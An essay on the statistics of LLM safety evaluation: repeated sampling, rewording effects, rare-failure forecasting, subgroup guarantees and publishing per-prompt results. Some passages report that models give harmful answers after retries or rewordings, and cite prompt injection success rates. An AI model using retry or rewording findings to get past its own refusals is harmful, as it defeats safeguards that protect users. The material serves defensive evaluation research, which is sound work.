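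The average failure rate in the shallow test was 14.4%, with three models at roughly 7% to 11% and one at 31.9%. Yet 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. The other 18.3% must have failed about 79% of the time on average (14.4 ÷ 18.3). If every prompt had failed at its model's average rate, only about 65% of pairs would have had no failures, so the failures were concentrated in relatively few prompts.

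A prompt with no failures in three responses may still fail often. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, calculated as for a subgroup, is 63%. After 100 responses without a failure, the bound is 3%.

Many prompts that had passed three times failed occasionally in the deep test. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 responses. Models with similar scores on the shallow test had failure rates on the deep test that differed by up to a factor of two, and some models changed rank. Failures also occurred at temperature 0.

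Broadwater's conclusion that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk is true of the number of prompts that can fail. There is no reason for it to be true of the overall failure rate, because the expected average is the same with three responses per prompt as with 100. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show the difference in a larger follow-up, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They sent all 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts to two of the models, five times each in one run and 150 times each in another.

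| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 responses each | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 responses each | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall failure rates hardly changed, but the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Even so, only 27% of the prompts ever failed with Qwen. If every prompt had failed at the same 7.54% rate, practically all of the prompts would have failed at least once in 150 responses.

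Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen passed five times out of five, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the longer run. Prompts close in meaning to ones that had already failed were more likely to fail. Five passes on one prompt alone give an upper bound of 45% on its failure rate, but results from thousands of other prompts show that a rate near that is unlikely.

Counting every prompt that fails at least once makes the result very sensitive to grading errors. If a grader wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of safe responses, 14% of the prompts that never fail would appear to fail at least once in 150 responses. The AI grader in this study agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses, so some of the newly discovered failures are probably false alarms.

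Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (February 2026) used about 90 prompts in 18 categories. Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on the shallow test, where 1 is perfectly safe, but their failure rates on the deep test were 19.5% and 7.8%. The number of responses can't account for the whole difference. Applying the shallow test's scoring rule to the deep test's results gives scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Chance is very unlikely to put these so far below the shallow scores, so something else about the scoring or the test conditions probably differed.

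The comparison between the models also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS if only harmful answers count, 11 times as often if failures to refuse count too, and 2.5 times as often if incoherent answers are added. The papers also differ on temperature. In Broadwater's April study, repeated sampling amplified the effect, while in February three of the four models had fairly stable failure rates and GPT-OSS failed less at higher temperatures. Gemma's failure rate was 19.5% in February and 0.63% in September on prompts from the same benchmark, which is another reason not to give much weight to the absolute figures.

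Sampling many responses to each prompt reveals many more prompts that occasionally fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. They compared one response at temperature 0 with 10,000 responses at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, 1 response | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
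|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature. One harmful answer in 10,000 matters little to someone who asks once, but it does matter to a company that receives the same request a million times and to an attacker who automates the retries.

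Some requests need very few retries before a model complies. Larsen sent each prompt 20 times to each of four models, at several temperatures. In 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, the model fully complied at least once, and for the median pair among those 454, a user would expect to need only two tries. Twenty responses usually miss a compliance rate well below 5%, so the 454 pairs leave out most of those in which the model rarely complies.

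### Forecasting rare failures

A test set has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model answers billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate failures that are too rare to appear in the test. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic. Their method relies on the prompts with the highest failure rates:

1. Estimate the failure rate p of each test prompt, even if it is tiny.
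2. Convert each rate into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the 10 highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. To forecast the worst prompt among n, extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a rate.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line.

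For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has a failure rate of at least 0.01% and 1 in 1,000 has a rate of at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or to 75% of its previous value. On a straight line, it falls to 75% again with every further factor of 10:

| Share of prompts | Failure rate of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Test |
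| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The forecast rates also give the chance of at least one failure when n prompts are each sent once. This chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over the n prompts, where p is each prompt's forecast failure rate. It can be high even if no single prompt has a high rate.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value, as were 72% of all their forecasts of the worst prompt's failure rate. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful answer, which researchers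 can calculate without sampling responses. In a smaller test that sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of the worst prompt's rate were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 normally takes tens of thousands of sampled responses. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so an outside buyer usually can't use it.

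The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model, or users who find new uses for it, would break that assumption. The line also depends on only 10 prompts, so a different test set can give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of billions of prompts.

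A rare type of prompt can defeat the method even if the distribution stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a type making up a fraction ε of all prompts is missing from a test of m prompts but appears at least once among N later ones:

(1 − ε)ᵐ × (1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ)

If 1 in 100,000 prompts is in a rare dialect, there is a 99% chance that the dialect will be missing from a test of 1,000 prompts but appear in the million real prompts that follow. The forecast would then be based entirely on other prompts, and it would not reveal whether the model always failed in that dialect.

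### Other wordings of the same request

Even if Anthropic's test set included the question that the drug counsellor's client in Delhi wants to ask, the client would probably word it differently. Evaluators usually test one wording of a request and treat the result as applying to the others, but each wording is a separate prompt with its own failure rate. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, not meant to trick the model, could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

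In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 370 harmful requests in five versions: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent each version to five models at temperature 0. The table gives the percentage of requests that received an unsafe answer.

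| Model | Standard wording | Worst single version | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe answers to each of the four other versions than to the standard wording, and about half as many to three of them. Yet for 13% of the requests, its answer was safe in the standard wording and unsafe in at least one other version. Its average doesn't show this because its answers to other requests changed from unsafe to safe. Across the five models, the share of requests that changed from safe to unsafe in this way ranged from 5% to 13%.

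Testing a request in several wordings gives it more chances to fail, so Zhou and colleagues also sent the standard wording five times to two of the models. None of the 370 requests that had been safe became unsafe, which suggests that the new failures came from the changes in wording and not from random variation. Still, a pass in one wording is some evidence that a request will pass in others. If results for different wordings had been independent, 26% to 58% of requests would have failed in at least one of them, instead of the observed 12% to 28%.

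A test-set result is weaker evidence about a single prompt when the request is ambiguous and could have a harmless or harmful purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 such requests, each in five wordings. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21%. For 25%, some answers were safe and others weren't. The paper attributes these mixed results to wording, but most of the models ran at their default temperature, so some models would probably also have given mixed answers to a single wording if asked repeatedly.

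Rewording can also turn a helpful answer into a refusal. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts in the same ways, models answered the original but refused at least one reworded version for 6% to 18% of the prompts, depending on the model. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) also found that models answered some versions of a harmless prompt and refused others, an inconsistency that the overall refusal rate had hidden.

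Tests of ability have the same problem. *The Wording Effect* (2026) looks for correct answers that become wrong, and wrong ones that become correct, when a problem is reworded without changing its solution. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), paraphrasing lowered models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking. One wording per question may therefore be enough to choose between two models, even if it poorly predicts how either will answer a particular user.

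## What testing would support a claim about a part

To support a claim about Korean prompts, evaluators can decide in advance to test them, and then test enough of them. The number they need depends on the failure rate they want to rule out and on how many other subgroups they want to make claims about.

### Subgroups named in advance

Suppose a buyer wants evidence that the failure rate is at most 1% in each of the 112 combinations of policy area and language. Testing 299 independent, randomly chosen prompts per combination is enough for 95% confidence if the model fails on none of them, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. That makes 33,488 prompts in all.

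Those prompts support the claim about all 112 combinations together only if every prompt passes. If the evaluator also wants to make separate claims about the combinations with no failures, with 95% confidence that all of those claims hold, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 768 prompts per combination, or 86,016 in all.

Even a very safe model would probably fail at least once in such a test. If the true failure rate were 0.1% in every combination, a tenth of the limit, about 29 of the 112 combinations would have at least one failure in 299 prompts. An evaluator can allow for this by testing 473 prompts in each combination and accepting up to one failure. A combination with a true rate of 0.1% would then have a 92% chance of meeting the standard, compared with 74% if the evaluator tested 299 prompts and accepted no failures.

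Separate claims about areas and languages need far fewer prompts than claims about their combinations, because each prompt counts toward both an area and a language. With 43 prompts per combination (4,816 in all), each area has 301 prompts and each language has 688. If none fail, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below 1% for every area and every language. For the drug counsellor's combination, Hindi prompts about illegal substances, it is 6.7%. The 4,816 prompts also have to be different requests. If they are 688 requests translated into seven languages, each area has only 43 independent requests.

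An evaluator who samples ordinary traffic at random needs many prompts to get enough from a small subgroup. If 1% of messages are in Korean, she needs about 29,900 messages to get 299 Korean ones. In stratified sampling, she decides how many prompts to take from each subgroup and draws them at random within it, so she needs only the 299 Korean ones.

To get the overall rate, the evaluator then has to weight each subgroup's failure rate by its real share of the test set. Suppose an evaluator repeats the invented test with 500 prompts from the subgroup and 500 from the rest, and finds 150 failures in the subgroup and 3 in the rest. In this sample 15.3% of the prompts failed, but the subgroup makes up only 5% of the original set, so the overall rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.6%, or about 2%. The margin of error for the subgroup is 4 percentage points, compared with almost 13 when it had 50 prompts.

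### Reporting the worst group

An evaluator with results for each subgroup can report the highest failure rate next to the average. Anthropic does something close to this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. On one benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts had a success rate of 1.0% against Fable 5.1 overall. The rate was 4.1% when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

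A breakdown can even show that a result mostly describes a different model from the one named. In another of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, on coding tasks, 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. But safeguards had diverted about 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The diverted requests may have been different in kind, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of the two models, but the overall 9.26% is weak evidence about Fable 5.1's own answers.

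Scores for different groups are comparable only if the graders apply the same standard to each group. Anthropic warns against comparing its multi-turn scores across risk areas because each area has its own grading rubric.

The worst observed rate also tends to exaggerate how bad the worst group is, especially when there are many small groups. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in all 112 combinations and each has 30 prompts. There is an 83% chance that at least one combination will have five or more failures, a rate of 17% or higher. A report that named this combination as the model's weak point would be mistaking chance for a real difference. Publishing the number of prompts and failures in every group lets readers judge whether chance could explain the worst rate.

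### Guarantees for groups that nobody named

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that give guarantees about new cases while assuming little about the data, mainly that the old and new cases come from the same source. Suppose a company's filter gives each prompt a risk score, and the company has scored 99 prompts known to be harmful. The filter blocks every prompt that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of the 99. If there are no ties, a new harmful prompt is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the five lowest places, so the chance of a miss is 5%.

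The guarantee holds even if the filter's scores are poor, but the 5% is an average over all harmful prompts. If one in 20 harmful prompts is in Korean and the filter gives those prompts very low scores, it could miss all the Korean ones and still meet the guarantee.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied how far such guarantees can go. Their example is a doctor who predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg. Such predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like themselves. Earlier researchers had proved that, at least when patients' measurements vary continuously, a method can offer this without further assumptions only if its prediction intervals have infinite average length. In that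 case, no other patient in the data has exactly the same measurements, so learning from the others requires an assumption, such as that similar patients respond similarly.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for averages over cases with given features. The failure rate of an untested prompt is such an average.

A more modest goal is 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method that is right for 99.5% of all patients achieves this automatically, because its overall error rate is at most εw (here 5% × 10%, or 0.5%). Barber and colleagues proved that no other method can protect every such group with intervals that are meaningfully shorter on average.

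To get an overall miss rate of 0.5%, the company would collect 199 harmful prompts and set its filter to block everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring prompt. That could block a great many harmless messages.

### Guarantees for a chosen family of groups

A guarantee for every group requires such wide intervals because it must cover groups that make no sense, such as one made up of the patients the method got wrong. Barber and colleagues therefore also considered guarantees for a limited family of groups. Their method makes each patient's interval wide enough for every sufficiently large group in the family that the patient belongs to.

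Whether this is practical depends on how flexible the family of groups is. A family's flexibility is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that it can split in every possible way. A family that can pick out almost any selection from more than twice as many cases as the data contain is no more practical than one that includes every possible group. If the VC dimension is small relative to the amount of data, the intervals can be nearly as short as those of a method of the same type that knows the true distribution. Seven languages and 16 policy areas make a very inflexible family, which helps evaluators.

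Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method for families whose groups overlap, as languages and policy areas do. In one version, the accuracy in each group is at least the target and exceeds it by at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of the group)

where n is the number of cases used to set the intervals. The excess represents unnecessary caution. For 23 groups (seven languages and 16 areas of equal size) and 33,488 cases, it is at most 1.1 points in each area. With 4,816 cases the formula gives 7.6 points, which is no limit at all for a 95% target, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. The guarantee of at least 95% holds in both cases.

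The guarantee also covers people whose cases differ from the original ones only in how much weight each group gets, such as a user who sends twice as many Hindi prompts. But it is still an average within each group, so separate guarantees for Hindi prompts and for prompts about illegal substances don't cover Hindi prompts about illegal substances unless the evaluator adds that combination to the family.

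Multicalibration applies a similar idea to forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if about 5% of the prompts given a 5% chance of failure do fail, and the same is true for every other forecast value. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within each group in a chosen family. In the invented test set, forecasting 2% for every prompt is calibrated overall but not in the subgroup, where 30% fail. Forecasting 30% for the subgroup and 0.53% for the rest is calibrated in both, but these better forecasts don't make the model any safer. According to *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), multicalibrated forecasts exist for any collection of large subsets, and the forecaster need be only slightly more complex than a description of those subsets.

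### Checking very many groups

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show why an evaluator might want to test many groups. They imagine a program that accepts all black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the program accepts half of each gender and half of each race. Separate checks by race and gender would find equal acceptance rates, although the program rejects every black woman.

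Checking all the combinations soon becomes difficult. Different selections from 20 yes-or-no features define more than a million groups. Each added feature doubles the number of groups, although the amount of data required grows only in proportion to the number of features. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding out whether any group is treated unfairly is as hard as a machine learning problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, the task is to find a simple rule that predicts an outcome somewhat better than chance, even if no rule predicts it perfectly. For a safety test, the outcome would be whether a prompt fails.

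Searching for a group with bad results is computationally hard in the worst case, even when simple rules define the groups. In practice, ordinary learning methods often work anyway, and Kearns and colleagues used fast regression methods to audit a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. An evaluator can search for bad groups of prompts in the same way, but even if she finds none, one may still exist.

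### Searching for bad subgroups

Automated searches can also suggest groups that nobody thought of. Some tools look for combinations of known features with high error rates, and others write new test questions. *ProbeLLM* (2026) writes new questions and sorts the resulting failures into clusters. It found more clusters in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86). Because such a tool looks for failures, the error rate it finds is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see a failure.

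A group that stands out in a search may do so by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a way to check. Their procedure, JANUS, works in three steps:

1. Divide the test cases into a discovery set and a holdout set, and fix a list of yes-or-no features before looking at the errors.
2. On the discovery set, compare the error rates with and without each feature. Then shuffle the feature labels at random to see how large a difference chance can produce, and keep the features whose differences stand out.
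3. Report a feature only if the difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

The first test of JANUS used 160 questions about linked tables, some of them designed to need a long chain of lookups. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern, four related ones, and one for the position of the information. The difference for long chains was 67 points on the discovery set and 48 points on the holdout set. Differences found by searching for large ones often shrink like this, although three of the six confirmed differences were larger on the holdout set.

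JANUS confirmed no differences in error rate on samples from two public benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the errors were evenly spread, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of tests this small, JANUS failed to confirm a real difference of 15 points more than 90% of the time. A difference had to be at least 36 points to have about an 80% chance of being confirmed.

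Checking findings on fresh data reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS still picked out at least one feature in 23% of discovery sets in the setup with the most features. The holdout check reduced this to 8.5%. With Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the rate was 4.6% before the holdout check and 1.4% after it.

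A claim about a part has to be tested on prompts that were not used to form it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses one language model to propose how two others differ and a second to test the proposal on held-out responses, without telling it which model wrote them. The paper keeps all responses to a prompt in the same set, since they can be nearly identical. Broadwater and Broadwater used results from some prompts to predict which others would hide failures, then checked the predictions by sampling many more responses.

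### Publishing results for each prompt

Outsiders can search for subgroups with poor results only if they have the results for individual prompts. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* that AI researchers should publish these results, along with breakdowns by relevant features. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) also argues for releasing each item's content, the test conditions, the model's response and the score. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

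One of its analyses covers a benchmark of simple deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups matched the answers. Nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell in one group and all those with the answer "sheep" in another. So the models' scores depended partly on which animals they tended to name, not just on their ability to deduce. The data revealed this even though few people would have thought to break down the average by animal.

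A reader who cares only about known subgroups needs much less. Anthropic could answer the counsellor's question about the prompts in its single-turn test by publishing a 112-row table with the number of prompts and failures in each row. The table would not reveal any of the prompts.

Current practice falls well short of the testing needed to support a claim about a part. A review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues found that only 34% state explicitly which risks they leave out. About 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer rather than a number. The review recommends documenting blind spots, recording the exact version of the model, prompts and grader, and calling a result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability. Educational testing has firmer norms. Its professional standards call for evidence about a test's internal structure when a single score is meant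 to summarize ability.

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark and reported its results for a specific population. They estimate that 4.2% of US teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about non-suicidal self-injury receive responses that show too little empathy or understanding. They specify the users, the product, the topic and the kind of failure. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers use each product, and on an AI grader that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 responses. The researchers state these assumptions and the grader's accuracy, so readers can question them.

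### Objections

The main objection to testing every subgroup is the time it takes. If a person spends one minute checking each response, 33,488 responses take about 14 working weeks and 86,016 take about 36. Writing that many different requests in seven languages would probably take longer. Ai2 found that a well-chosen 10% of a benchmark's questions gave nearly the same picture of which models were stronger. But the same cut would weaken a claim about a small subgroup's failure rate, because going from 299 prompts to 30 raises the upper bound on that rate after zero failures from 1% to 9.5%. A developer who can't test every subgroup fully would do better to test fewer subgroups than to use fewer prompts in each, starting with the subgroups where a failure would do the most harm.

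Publishing the data takes less work than testing, because the evaluator already has the responses. She still has to convert and check the data, and someone has to maintain a shared archive.

Published prompts can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well on the test without being safer in general. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter out known prompts, and that outsiders can use the data to investigate suspected leaks. It also accepts holding prompts back, limiting access to verified researchers and delaying release. Filtering depends on developers' cooperation, so these other safeguards matter more for a test that evaluators want to reuse.

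Privacy is a problem when prompts come from real users. Anthropic sampled real traffic to test its cybersecurity safeguards and had a language model grade the conversations, using a method that reports only aggregate results. Publishing the conversations would undo that privacy protection. Even a table of counts could expose someone if a row covered very few people, so evaluators may need to merge small rows.

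A detailed breakdown could help attackers by showing them which language or topic to try. This is a good reason to fix a serious weakness before publishing it, and to withhold harmful responses. It is a weaker reason to withhold the counts permanently, since a determined attacker can test seven languages without help, while a clinic may not have the time or skill to do so. Ai2 also notes that someone could use question-level data to remove the most revealing safety questions and create a test that an unsafe model would pass, but it considers the added transparency worth the risk.

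### A claim rewritten

Anthropic's September system card says of its single-turn election test that the model "declined nearly every violative prompt" on both the API and claude.ai, while "refusing none of the harmless prompts". "Nearly every" could describe a count or a rate, and "declined" is narrower than what the test measured, which was whether responses helped with the requested harm. The card's own figures support a more precise version:

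Anthropic tested the model, without its additional production safeguards, on 300 single messages about elections that violated its Usage Policy and 300 that did not. The model responded harmlessly to 299 of the violating messages on the API without a system prompt and to all 300 on claude.ai, and it refused none of the permitted messages in either setting. If the violating messages were independent random draws from all such messages, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 1.6% on the API and 1.0% on claude.ai, taking each setting separately. Every subgroup of the violating messages tested had at most one failure on the API and none on claude.ai. However, Anthropic has not published the number of messages in each language or for each type of election request, so these results give no upper confidence bound for any language or request type. The results also do not cover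 longer conversations. In a separate multi-turn election test, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 90% of conversations on the API and 88% on claude.ai.
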